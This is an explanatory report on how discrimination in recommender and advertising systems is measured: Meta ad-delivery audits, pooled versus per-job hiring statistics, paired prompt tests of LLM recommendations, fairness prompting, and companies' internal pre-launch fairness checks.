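
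The settlement provided for court oversight only until 27 June 2026, so the reductions measured under it are not evidence of how Meta delivers housing adverts now. Legal pressure in the United States has also weakened. One of the two grounds for the Justice Department's case was disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal results, even without intent to discriminate. A 2025 executive order by President Trump put that doctrine under scrutiny.

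### European rulings on job adverts

In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body, found that Meta had discriminated indirectly by sex in showing job adverts to Facebook users. The campaign group Global Witness had bought adverts for real vacancies without targeting either sex. Facebook showed the receptionist adverts mostly to women and the mechanic adverts mostly to men. In October 2025 France's Defender of Rights, an official watchdog for discrimination complaints, reached the same conclusion about Facebook in France and gave Meta three months to explain what it would do.

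Meta said it disagreed with the French decision and was considering its options. It had earlier pointed out that it doesn't let advertisers target job adverts by gender, but this doesn't answer the complaint, because Global Witness hadn't targeted its adverts by gender. Neither body can fine Meta or force it to change its system.

The jobs in these tests needed different skills, so the tests lack the control that the 2021 audit added. This is less of an obstacle under European equality law, where evidence that suggests discrimination shifts the burden of proof to the company. The company, which has access to the model, then has to justify the difference.

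### When pooled figures hide the disparity

Hiring software offers a rare example of outsiders working with a company's own records. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained data on about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the applicants had played online games designed by pymetrics, a company that sells screening software. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model then marked each applicant as "recommend" or "do not recommend". Under the data agreement, pymetrics could not edit or veto the research.

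The study examined the screening of job applicants, which differs from recommending films or adverts. The applicants had already found the job, and any number of them could pass, so they weren't competing for a few places in a list. The study can't show how often recommendation models disadvantage a group, but it shows how the choice of average can hide a disparity.

US regulators look for possible discrimination when a group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the gap is too large to be due to chance. Across all positions together, 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants passed, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the 0.8 threshold. Earlier research by pymetrics staff had also found no problem in pooled data. When Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately, 10.6% of them failed the test for Black applicants and 5.3% failed it for Asian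 applicants. The positions that failed for Black applicants received 26% of all applications from Black people.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, uses warehouse and finance jobs to show how combining results across jobs can make a racial disparity in one of them look smaller. Suppose 60% of white applicants pass for either job, while 70% of Black applicants pass for warehouse jobs and 40% for finance jobs. If equal numbers of Black applicants apply for each, their overall pass rate is 55%, which is 0.92 times the white rate. For finance jobs alone, the ratio is 0.67.

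When hundreds of positions are tested separately, some will fail by chance. Bommasani and colleagues corrected for this statistically, which cut the number of positions that failed for Black applicants from 136 to 82. The same corrected test found a disadvantage for white applicants in only 0.5% of positions, so chance is unlikely to explain the remaining 82. Missing data is a more serious limitation. About 60% of applicants didn't state their race, and the study left out positions where too few did. The researchers think they therefore undercounted the problem, and they probably did undercount the people affected. But the pass rates could be off in either direction if applicants who stated their race differed from those who didn't.

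Pooling would be just as misleading in an audit of adverts. If Facebook showed a lumber job advert to an audience that was 90% male and a cashier job advert to an equally large audience that was 15% male, the combined audience would be close to half men and half women. That average would make the platform appear to treat the sexes equally, even though few women saw the lumber job and few men saw the cashier job.

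Access also let the researchers test how applicants would have fared if they had applied elsewhere. At their request, pymetrics ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of the models, although many people had in reality failed every screening they took. An outside auditor of adverts can't rerun decisions this way, because each auction happens only once and the auditor can't see the competing advertisers.

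### Unequal delivery is not proof of amplification

Advert audits measure the skew in what a platform shows, but not in the data its model learned from, so they can't determine whether the model amplified the skew. Suppose that 60% of the people who see an engineering advert are men. The platform has amplified the skew if men supplied 55% of the clicks on similar adverts in the training data, reproduced it if they supplied 60%, and reduced it if they supplied 70%, but the advertiser's report would be the same in all three cases.

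The workforce figures that Imana and colleagues used in 2021 can't show whether Facebook's model amplified the bias in its training data. The model presumably learned from what users did on Facebook and elsewhere online, not from Nvidia's staff list. If the Nvidia advert had reached an audience that was 40% female, that audience would have been less skewed than Nvidia's workforce but could still have been more skewed than the clicks the model learned from.

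Auditors also cannot see the candidate adverts. The retrieval stage may never have selected the lumber advert for most women, or the ranking stage may have scored another advert higher. Auditors see the same result in both cases, but the company would need to fix a different part of the system in each.

Outsiders also can't observe what people would have wanted. Jobs that require similar qualifications can differ in appeal, and women might be more interested in working for Netflix than for Nvidia. If so, Facebook's predictions could be accurate, and the skew would reflect a real difference in interest. The transparent pictures show that Facebook's predictions caused a skew, but not whether those predictions were wrong.

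The audits are stronger evidence about unequal access than about amplification, but a model can break employment or housing law merely by repeating an old pattern. The audits also cover only a few adverts on systems that have since changed. The main Facebook results date from 2019 and 2021, before Meta introduced the Variance Reduction System. Repeating them is expensive and slow, since the 2021 audit cost close to $5,000 in adverts and took months to prepare.

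### Access and risk duties under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives outsiders a legal way to get some of the missing information. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which include Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube. Article 34 requires these services to assess, at least once a year, the serious risks they create for society, including risks to the right to non-discrimination, and to consider how their recommendation and advertising systems contribute. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find, and Article 37 requires them to pay for a yearly independent audit.

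The Act doesn't specify how to measure skew or set a limit on it, so a platform can choose how to test for discrimination. It could report an average over all job adverts, which would hide differences between jobs.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers request data that is already public on a platform, such as posts and view counts. Since 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect, they can also apply for internal data. They apply to a national regulator, which for Meta is Ireland's media commission. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. Their project must help people understand or reduce a risk the Act covers. The rules mention data used to personalise recommendations and the results of A/B tests, both of which advert auditors lack. A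 platform can ask the regulator to amend a request if it doesn't have the data, or if handing it over would endanger security or trade secrets.

Platforms have not always complied with the easier of these duties, which is to give researchers access to public data. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to obtain such data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data and for shortcomings in its public archive of adverts.

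Researchers with internal records could test for amplification directly by comparing delivery with the clicks that a model learned from. Gender would be the easiest trait to study, because many users state it. Platforms often hold no reliable record of race or religion, and a right of access doesn't oblige them to create one. Even complete logs would record only how people responded to adverts that the platform chose to show them. Someone would have to show the lumber advert to a random sample of women to learn whether they would have clicked on it, and advertisers cannot make Facebook do that.

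## Paired tests of recommendations by large language models

Researchers test the recommendations of large language models by adding a trait such as gender to a request and checking whether the recommendations change. These models are programs, such as ChatGPT, that learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. They are much easier to test than Facebook's advert auctions, which auditors can't rerun, because anyone can send a chatbot the same request a hundred times and change one word.

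### Recommending without a viewing log

When someone types "I loved *Memento*. What should I watch next?", a language model writes the titles that its training text makes likely after such a request. It has no table of who watched what, so reviews, fan forums and lists of similar films supply the associations that collaborative filtering would take from viewing histories. A language model can also be one part of a larger system, as Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems*. A service might give it a user's history or have it re-rank candidates from an ordinary retrieval stage.

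The skew in these recommendations starts with the text the model was trained on. The model can more easily produce films that critics and fans discuss constantly than obscure ones. If writers often describe romances as films for women, the model can learn that link without any data on what women watch. Bias disparity compares recommendations with a group's past selections, but the training text contains no count of those selections. A paired test instead measures whether stating a trait changes the list.

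### Comparing two lists

The researcher writes a neutral request, such as "I am a fan of this director, please suggest five films", and a copy that says "I am a female fan". Everything else stays the same. The two requests might produce these invented lists:

| Place | Neutral request | Request from a female fan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Memento* | *Arrival* |
| 2 | *Heat* | *Memento* |
| 3 | *Arrival* | *Notting Hill* |
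| 4 | *Casablanca* | *Casablanca* |
| 5 | *Alien* | *Little Women* |

The simplest comparison is overlap. The lists share three films and contain seven distinct films in total, so their overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. The nearest-neighbour method uses the same calculation to compare two users' histories.

Overlap ignores rank, although people pay most attention to the top of a list. One remedy is to give the five places in the woman's list 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and add up the points of the films that also appear in the neutral list. *Arrival*, *Memento* and *Casablanca* earn 5 + 4 + 2 = 11 of the 15 points, or 0.73. If the same three films had filled the bottom three places, the score would be 0.40. Another measure is whether the shared films keep their order. *Memento* and *Arrival* have swapped, but both still come before *Casablanca*, so two of the three pairs keep their order.

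These measures count only exact matches, so when a model writes its recommendations freely, "registered nurse" and "staff nurse" count as completely different jobs. *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro, 2026) therefore also compares meaning, using BERTScore. This method turns the words of each recommended title into lists of numbers and measures how close the numbers are.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce two different lists. A difference between two lists therefore doesn't show by itself that the trait caused it. If repeating the neutral request also gives an average overlap of 0.43, the test has found no effect of gender. In a test of hiring decisions, *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) compared the effect of changing applicants' demographic details with the effect of running the model again. Both changed the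 shortlists by about the same amount, and for one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, changing the details had the smaller effect.

Researchers can switch off most of the randomness in a model's output, but any extra word might still change the list of recommendations. A good control is to add a detail that shouldn't matter, such as a hobby. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) included this control when they sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models. The models rated otherwise identical applications equally, whether they differed in race or in a hobby. None of the 36 preplanned comparisons showed a demographic effect after correction for multiple testing, and appearing first in a list helped an applicant as much as any demographic detail did.

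Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the models nearly always recognised an undisguised audit as a test. A request from "a female fan" followed by one from "a male fan" does almost nothing to disguise the audit, though a model that sees each request separately has less evidence of a test. The form of the question also affects the results. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) describes four audits of decision-making models that disagreed, partly because their methods differed. In one, removing the option to answer "don't know" turned abstentions into confident stereotyped choices.

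### From ChatGPT in 2023 to Gemini in 2026

The paired test of language-model recommendations goes back to Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?* Their benchmark, FaiRLLM, covers eight sensitive attributes, and they concluded that ChatGPT's recommendations were unfair. Many later researchers have used their main score, the sensitive-to-neutral similarity range (SNSR). For each group *a*, such as women or men, the researcher averages the similarity between that group's lists and the neutral lists, then subtracts the lowest average from the highest:

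$$\text{SNSR} = \max_a \overline{\text{Sim}}(a) - \min_a \overline{\text{Sim}}(a)$$

If women's lists overlap with the neutral lists by 0.43 on average and men's by 0.67, the range is 0.24. A related score, SNSV, is the standard deviation of the group averages, here 0.12.

A range of 0.24 means that stating one gender changes the list more than stating the other, not that women got worse films. A range of zero can mean that no group's list changed or that every group's list changed equally. Rotar and colleagues found something close to the second case when they described news readers as students, parents or retired people. The lists for all the age groups had almost nothing in common with the neutral ones, but the range for overlap was at most 0.011, which looks almost perfectly fair.

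In February 2026, Sah, Lian and colleagues applied the method to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *Uncertainty and Fairness Awareness in LLM-Based Recommendation Systems*. They asked the model for 25 films or songs on behalf of fans of 1,000 directors and 1,000 musical artists, and tried 31 descriptions covering eight traits. The table gives the range for overlap.

| Trait | Films | Music |
|---|---|---|
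| Religion | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Continent | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Occupation | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Nationality | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Race | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Age | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Gender | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Fat or thin | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Religion had by far the largest effect. The main result in the paper's abstract, a range of 0.1363, is for continent in music recommendations and is less than half the range for religion. Comparisons between traits are rough because a range tends to be larger when it covers more groups, and Sah and colleagues tested seven nationalities but only two genders. The number of groups can't explain the result for religion, which had only four.

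When the requests were in French, lists for "African" and "Asian" fans were still less like the neutral lists than lists for "American" fans were. One possible reason is that Gemini's training text made an American the default listener. Misspelling "African" as "Afrian" widened the gap, which suggests that the measured difference depends partly on unfamiliar wording as well as on the trait.

Sah and colleagues also discuss uncertainty, which they define through entropy. Entropy is zero if a model always gives the same answer and rises as its probabilities spread over more answers. Their evidence on uncertainty comes mostly from other people's work, such as experiments by Kweon and colleagues (2025) on film and grocery data. In those experiments, small changes to the request greatly altered the recommendations, and higher entropy went with lower accuracy. Sah and colleagues ran Gemini with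 its randomness set to zero, so their own lists can't show how much the results would vary between runs.

They also added personality descriptions to the requests and scored how evenly these affected the lists. If the lists for two personalities had similarities of 0.6 and 0.8 to the neutral list, each would be 0.1 from the average, giving a score of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The score's range across demographic groups was only 0.03 to 0.04 for every trait. A high score isn't necessarily good, because someone who mentions being shy or adventurous when asking for a film probably wants the answer to reflect it.

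### Whose posts a model selects

Language models also rank posts by other people, which can affect whose posts get exposure. *Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the social network X was using its model Grok to rank both of its main feeds by November 2025. In this April 2026 audit, the researchers gave GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 100 posts at a time from X, Bluesky or Reddit and asked for the best ten. They used six instructions, such as "Rank these posts" or a request for the most informative ones, and repeated each combination of model, platform and instruction 100 times. The models made 5,400 rankings and recommended 54,000 posts. The 540,000 "selections" in the paper's abstract are all the posts shown to the models.

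Researchers can compare the ten chosen posts with the 100 on offer, which gives this design a baseline that a film request lacks. All three models favoured polarising posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, posts from X had an average polarisation score of 0.45, and the recommended ones averaged about 0.65. The increase was about 0.10 on Bluesky and Reddit, where the available posts already averaged above 0.8 and the score had less room to rise. The prompt "Rank these posts" gives no objective, yet it increased polarisation more than asking for posts that would get likes, shares and comments.

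The audit also found that the models over-represented left-leaning authors on X by an average of 9 percentage points and under-represented right-leaning ones by 4.2. Left-leaning authors made up 17.9% of the pool and about 27% of the recommendations, while right-leaning authors made up 43.4% of the pool and about 39% of the recommendations. Right-leaning authors were still the larger group on these averages, which contradicts the paper's description of the effect as inverting the political make-up of the pool. The effect almost disappeared when the researchers asked for posts likely to be popular.

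These political labels are uncertain. Pagan and colleagues had two other language models infer each author's leaning from a profile and sample posts, and more than a third of the pool remained unclassified. The inference could also be circular, because the wording that indicates an author's politics might be the reason a ranking model chooses the post.

A November 2026 follow-up, *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026), avoided this problem by using post authors' self-reported traits. The researchers used 10,000 posts from X by 1,000 people who had answered a YouGov survey. They tested GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same six instructions and five levels of information, from the text alone to the text plus likes, follower counts and the author's traits. Each of the 90 combinations of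 model, instruction and information level ranked the same 100 sets of posts, so the researchers could add one kind of information and compare the results, as in a paired test.

The models' choices differed by author group even when they were given only the text of the posts. The share of posts by authors aged 65 or over was 3.5 percentage points higher among the posts the models chose than among those they didn't, while the share by authors aged 25 to 34 was 2.7 points lower. All three models under-represented Black authors, by 1.6 to 2.7 points.

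Part of the age difference comes from the topics people post about. The models strongly favoured posts about news and social issues, which made up 49% of posts by people aged 65 and over but only 15% of those by people aged 18 to 24. A model that favours news will therefore favour older authors even without any information about their age. When the researchers controlled for topic, length, tone and similar features, the demographic effects that had been statistically significant typically shrank by about a third, and most remained significant.

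Likes and follower counts generally widened the differences. Adding the authors' traits as well changed little, so hiding those traits from the model would not have evened out its choices. But the researchers never added traits to the text alone, so their result doesn't show what a model would do with a stated race or gender when it has no likes or follower counts.

The two audits differ on politics. In the November study, the models favoured left-leaning authors by 3.8 points and right-leaning authors by 2.6, and disfavoured centrists. This is the better evidence because it uses survey answers, although the people surveyed were older and more centrist than X's users overall. The April result may partly reflect the same preference for outspoken authors, since the models also disfavoured people whose politics the software couldn't classify.

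Neither audit tested personalised lists. Both measure which authors a model favours for a general audience. The differences could be smaller or larger in a real feed that also used each reader's history.

### Telling the model to be fair

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the request. In March 2026 Rotar and colleagues tested this with three small models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They took 300 users of a job site and 300 readers of Microsoft News, gave each model ten items from a person's history, and asked it to recommend five more. The neutral version of the request referred to "this user". The other versions replaced those words with "her", "him" or "them", or with a role that suggests an age, such as "a senior citizen".

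The researchers compared a plain request with three fairness instructions, making 12 combinations of model and request. One instruction told the model to act as an unbiased recommender, another asked it to reflect on possible biases, and the third told it to avoid bias regarding a named trait.

The instructions mostly reduced age bias but often made gender bias worse. The best result for age came from asking Llama to reflect on bias when recommending jobs, which cut the standard deviation between age groups by 74%, from 0.208 to 0.054. The table shows the range in overlap between "her", "him" and "them" in job recommendations.

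| Instruction | Gemma | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Act as an unbiased recommender | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Reflect on possible biases | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Avoid bias with regard to gender | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The gap grew in seven of the nine cases. The instruction that named gender reduced the gap for Llama and Mistral but tripled it for Gemma, so wording that works on one model may not work on another. One instruction also made Llama's recommendations noticeably less accurate, but the paper's text and results table are inconsistent about which one.

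The news recommendations showed a kind of overcorrection. When the request said "her" and included an instruction to avoid gender bias, the models recommended more stories about women's sport and women's achievements, while the lists for "him" and "them" barely changed. An instruction meant to ensure equal treatment would therefore lead the models to recommend different news to a woman and a man with the same reading history. Mentioning gender in the instruction may have increased its influence on the recommendations.

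### What the reproduction of FACTER confirmed

FACTER, a method that Fayyazi and colleagues published in 2025, is meant to improve on a fixed instruction by correcting the model as it runs. It gives each recommendation a score, which rises if the recommendation is inaccurate or differs in meaning from those for similar users with other traits. FACTER first sets a threshold that 90% of the scores in a calibration sample fall below. Any later recommendation that scores above it counts as a violation.

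Violations have two consequences. If the same pattern keeps recurring, such as romances for women, FACTER adds an instruction to avoid it. It also moves the threshold towards the score *S* of the violation:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = 0.95\,Q_{\text{old}} + 0.05\,S$$

If the threshold is 1.00 and a recommendation scores 1.60, the threshold rises to 1.03. A later recommendation that scores 1.02 would have been a violation before but now passes. The number of violations can therefore fall even if the recommendations don't improve.

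In *Reproducing FACTER*, Miró López-Feliu, van Loo and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the method and counted violations against both the moving threshold and the original one. The table gives their averages over three runs with Llama 3 8B.

| | MovieLens 1M | Amazon films and TV |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request, original threshold | 42.7 | 107.7 |
| FACTER, moving threshold | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| FACTER, original threshold | 35.3 | 110.7 |

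The researchers confirmed that violations fall sharply when the threshold moves, and found the same on two other models. When they measured violations against the original threshold, most of the improvement on MovieLens disappeared, and there was no improvement on Amazon. In a paired test that changed the users' stated traits, FACTER's recommendations on MovieLens changed slightly more than those from a plain request, with an average distance of 0.70 compared with 0.67. The Amazon data contain no real traits, so the researchers assigned them artificially, and those results don't apply to actual groups of customers.

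Miró López-Feliu and colleagues could not reproduce the accuracy that Fayyazi and colleagues had reported for FACTER. On MovieLens, they measured an nDCG of 0.029, compared with 0.445 originally. FACTER itself is unlikely to be the cause, because the plain request also scored much lower in the reproduction, at 0.035 compared with 0.458. Fayyazi and colleagues didn't fully specify how they decided which films counted as correct, and the researchers suspect that the two teams did this differently. Models that write titles freely also name films outside the catalogue. On MovieLens, the researchers could match only about three-quarters of the titles to a film in the data.

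When the model was given 40 films to rank, FACTER's nDCG rose to 0.438. On this easier task, measured against the original threshold, FACTER led to 60.3 violations on MovieLens, compared with 55.7 for a single fixed instruction telling the model to be fair and 61.3 for a plain request. Results varied enough between runs that these differences could be due to chance, so the test showed no clear benefit from FACTER over the fixed instruction, or from the fixed instruction over the plain request.

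### Should a stated trait change the list?

A changed list in a paired test is a warning sign of bias, but Ma and colleagues point out that it can also reflect real differences in preference. People usually mention what they think is relevant, so someone who asks for music "as a Muslim fan" may well want the answer to take that into account. The large effect of religion in the Gemini test could partly be a sensible response to an unusual request.

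CFaiRLLM, an alternative method that Ma and colleagues describe, tests whether a group loses any benefit when its list changes. Suppose a woman would enjoy three of the five films in each of the lists compared earlier. Their overlap is only 0.43, but she is equally well off with either. It is hard to know what she would enjoy, however, and if researchers estimate this from her viewing history, their estimate will reflect any skew in that history.

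The objection is much weaker for jobs, because gender is rarely a good reason to suggest different vacancies to two people with the same work history. Even in minor matters, a model can rely too heavily on a group label. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) collected 506 cases in which software agents made different everyday choices depending on the person they were told to represent. In 13 situations that offered a choice between privacy and visibility, agents representing non-binary people chose the more private option 71% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 77% with the Chinese model Qwen. The agents were guessing an individual's wishes from a label, although some non-binary people would want the more private option.

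The tests also may not match real use well, because people rarely state their race, religion or gender when they ask for a recommendation. Rotar and colleagues argue that job seekers are especially unlikely to do so, and therefore used pronouns and social roles in their tests. This is more realistic when a service writes the request for the user, but people who write their own requests use "I" rather than "her".

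The tests may exaggerate bias if users don't state their traits, but they can also understate it. A person's history can reveal gender, as Feng and colleagues showed with film ratings. If a language model can infer from ten past job applications that the user is probably a woman, its recommendations already reflect her gender even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Adding the word "her" would then change very little, and the test would wrongly suggest that gender has no effect. A stronger test would also vary the clues to gender in the history while keeping the person's skills and interests the same.

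### How long an audit result lasts

A company can change a language model without changing its name, so even a sound result may not stay true. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) studied this with the same kind of comparison, applied to investment decisions rather than recommendations. Facchini gave models a pitch for a start-up and had them decide how much to invest, varying the founder's name and university. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls in total.

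Only one of the four models from 2025, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a fixed date in its name, was still available under the same name and through the same service a year later. It received byte-for-byte identical requests, but its pattern of bias had changed. The advantage for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and an advantage of 0.30 for French names over white American ones disappeared.

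In a joint test of nine such effects, a change this large was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005). No single effect passed the strictest test, which accounted for differences between individual names and for the number of comparisons. There is therefore good evidence that something changed, but weaker evidence about which effects changed. Facchini also didn't record which model version answered in 2025, and OpenAI's billing records for that month were no longer available, so the earlier model is identified from the program that sent the requests.

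Changes can happen faster. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 favoured elite founders by 0.71 standard deviations in September 2026 and by 0.88 five weeks later, an increase that passed the strictest test. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced the switch in its changelog, but the model's replies did not show it.

The direction of the bias changed less than its size. Every model favoured founders from elite universities in every run of the original pitch. If recommendations behave similarly, an old audit may still indicate which kinds of bias to look for, but a company can't rely on the audit's figures for its current model. Providers promised zero to six months' notice before retiring a model, and in the two cases that Facchini could check, OpenAI and Mistral gave three months instead of the promised six. Google shut down Gemini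 2.0 Flash on 1 June 2026, less than two months after the April audit of social media posts reported results for it.

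## Checks made before launch inside companies

Before launching a recommendation model, a company's engineers can test it with access that outside auditors lack. They have the training data, the candidates at every stage, and a fixed version of the model that they can run as often as they like. They could therefore measure amplification directly, but the companies that have published their methods mostly measure how accurate the model's scores are for each group.

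*Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) sets out LinkedIn's process and applies it to one product. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) describes a Facebook (now Meta) team's approach, with content moderation as the main example. Neither paper gives a complete checklist, so the table combines them with other company papers and interviews into one sequence of checks.

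| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Name the harm and the groups | Documented at Meta and LinkedIn |
| Obtain or estimate group labels | Documented at LinkedIn |
| Compute results separately for each group | Documented at LinkedIn, Meta and Google |
| Test whether a gap exceeds chance | Documented at LinkedIn |
| Search for offensive pairings | Informal searches for unexpected results documented in interviews; systematic searches only recommended |
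| Have people from the affected cultures judge samples | Only recommended |
| Decide whether to release | Documented for one LinkedIn product |

"Documented" means that staff have described the step as part of their work, not that the company takes it before every launch. The company papers date from 2019 to 2024, so current practice may differ.

### Naming the harm and the groups

Bakalar and colleagues begin by listing the harms and benefits a system could bring to people in each group. The people responsible for the product and its policies then choose which harms matter most, and engineers check whether the system reflects that choice. Separating these jobs makes clear who has to act when something goes wrong. Suppose the film service's policy forbids hateful films beside documentaries about religious minorities but doesn't mention horror. A model that follows the policy will still allow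 the film about demonic possession beside them, and only the people who wrote the policy can fix that.

The Meta team also turns the choice into a number. If letting a bad item through is *c* times as costly as blocking a harmless one, total costs are lowest when the system blocks every item whose chance of being bad is above:

$$t = \frac{1}{1+c}$$

A film service that considers showing an insulting pairing 19 times as bad as blocking a harmless one should block any pairing with more than a 5% chance of being insulting. If an error is equally bad whichever group it affects, the same threshold should apply to every group. A company can decide to protect one group more strongly, but it has to make that decision openly instead of leaving it to a formula.

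LinkedIn distinguishes between members who view recommendations and members who appear in them. For members viewing job recommendations, it checks whether the quality of service in each group meets a minimum standard. When members compete for a few places in a list, it requires predictive parity, meaning that people with the same score should have equally good outcomes regardless of group. If 10% of the men with a certain score gain a new connection, so should 10% of the women with that score.

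Predictive parity requires a model's scores to be calibrated within each group, but a model can meet this standard and still amplify a skew. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues acknowledge that the standard can preserve existing inequalities. LinkedIn addresses those inequalities through product design, for example by telling recruiters when women are underrepresented in their search results.

Choosing which groups to check is difficult. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten companies and surveyed 267 practitioners. They found that teams often struggled to anticipate which groups and which kinds of unfairness to consider. If a team overlooks a group, it can miss harm to that group even when it carries out every later step correctly.

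### Finding out who belongs to which group

A company can't compare women's results with men's unless it knows people's gender. Bakalar and colleagues report that internet platforms may ask for age and gender but rarely collect or infer race, religion or sexual orientation. For some groups, Meta lacked the data to do any analysis. Holstein and colleagues found that teams often had demographic information only at a coarser level than the individual.

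LinkedIn asks its members for the demographic data it uses to test models for fairness. It had long collected gender and disability data, and in 2021 it launched a wider programme called Self-ID in the United States. More than 10 million members have shared some aspect of their identity. Engineers can't normally see these answers unencrypted. To test a model, its owner sends the model's scores to a separate system, which matches them with the group labels and returns only the fairness results.

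LinkedIn has studied adding deliberate errors to demographic labels to protect privacy. Suppose men and women are equally numerous and the system flips 10% of the gender labels at random. About 10% of the people in each labelled group then belong to the other sex, which shrinks any difference between the group averages to about 80% of its true size. Dividing the measured difference by 0.8 recovers the true one on average. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues would not use such labels to correct individual scores, because the company would knowingly give some people the wrong correction.

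Companies can estimate missing demographic labels, as Meta does when it infers race from surnames and postal codes. These estimates contain systematic errors of unknown size. If the Black users the software misclassifies are mainly those the recommendation model serves well, the measured gap between racial groups will be too large. Bakalar and colleagues call the effect of errors that correlate with model performance an open question.

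Missing labels can produce a false finding of bias. *LiFT* (Vasudevan, 2020) describes LinkedIn's toolkit for calculating fairness measures during regular model training. When LinkedIn used it on a model that helps keep members safe, the model seemed biased against people of "unknown" gender in one country. The company had recorded very few people there as male or female and had put everyone else in the unknown category, so the comparison relied on two tiny groups.

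### Computing results for each group

LinkedIn used the toolkit on three models, one of which ranks results for its jobs service. It tested that model using AUC, the chance that the model ranks a relevant result above an irrelevant one, and found no bias by gender or country. Equal AUC means that the model separates good matches from bad ones equally well for each group, but its lists may still change the mix of jobs each group had chosen before. Vasudevan points out that there are several other definitions of a fair ranking.

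Some measures can't all be equal for two groups at once. LinkedIn wanted another safety model to have high precision, the share of flagged cases that are bad. Suppose precision is 90% for both men and women, and the model catches 80% of the bad cases in each group. If 10% of the men's cases and 5% of the women's are bad, the model must wrongly flag 0.99% of the men's good cases but only 0.47% of the women's. In LinkedIn's data, false alarms were about equal, so the share of bad cases caught differed between genders. The company accepted this because human reviewers dealt with the cases the model missed.

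LinkedIn engineers checked the "People Also Viewed" feature, which suggests further profiles to someone viewing a member's profile, and found that its model scored women too low. Among people with similar scores, women gained more connections than men. Unequal group size was not an obvious cause, since women made up 45% of the recommended members. The engineers then used a small decision tree to split the data into eight groups with different prediction errors. The genders of the recommended member and the member whose profile was being viewed were among the most important splits, which suggested that gender was a likely source of the gap.

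Google has also tested a production model in this way. *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (2019) reports that the company measured and improved fairness for items from two sensitive groups, and notes that companies had published little about such work.

Testing each model separately can miss unfairness in the whole system. *From Models to Systems* (Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at LinkedIn, studies services that predict several actions, such as clicks and job applications, and add the predictions together using fixed weights. Suppose job A has a 30% chance of a click and a 5% chance of an application, while job B has 15% and 10%. One group of users values clicks and applications equally, so job A is worth 0.35 to them and job B 0.25. Another group values an application five times as much as a click, so job A is worth 0.55 to them and job B 0.65.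 If the service uses the first group's weights for everyone, it recommends job A to both groups, and the second group gets the job it values less even though every prediction was correct.

Retrieval can cause the same kind of loss. Hsu and colleagues note that engineers often judge retrieval by a single action, usually clicks, which may not be what a group values most. A check before launch should therefore include the final lists as well as each model's scores.

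### Could the gap be due to chance?

Even a model that treats two groups alike will show some gap between them in a limited sample. LinkedIn's toolkit uses a permutation test to check whether a gap could be due to chance. Engineers measure the gap between women and men, shuffle the gender labels at random, and measure it again, usually about 1,000 times. If the original gap is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, it is unlikely to be due to chance. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) explains the test and improves it.

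The simple permutation test, which shuffles people between groups, raises too many false alarms when the groups differ in some way other than the error rate being tested. DiCiccio and colleagues simulated two groups of 200 people and a model that missed 10% of the positive cases in each. One group had about 160 positive cases and the other about 40. Because the second group had so few, the gap between the measured miss rates varied by chance with a standard deviation of about 5.3 percentage points. Shuffling gave each group about 100 positive cases, which reduced the standard deviation to 4.2 points. As a result, the test falsely indicated bias in 12.2% of the simulations instead of the intended 5%. Dividing each gap by its estimated standard error before comparing the gaps reduced the false alarms to 4.9%.

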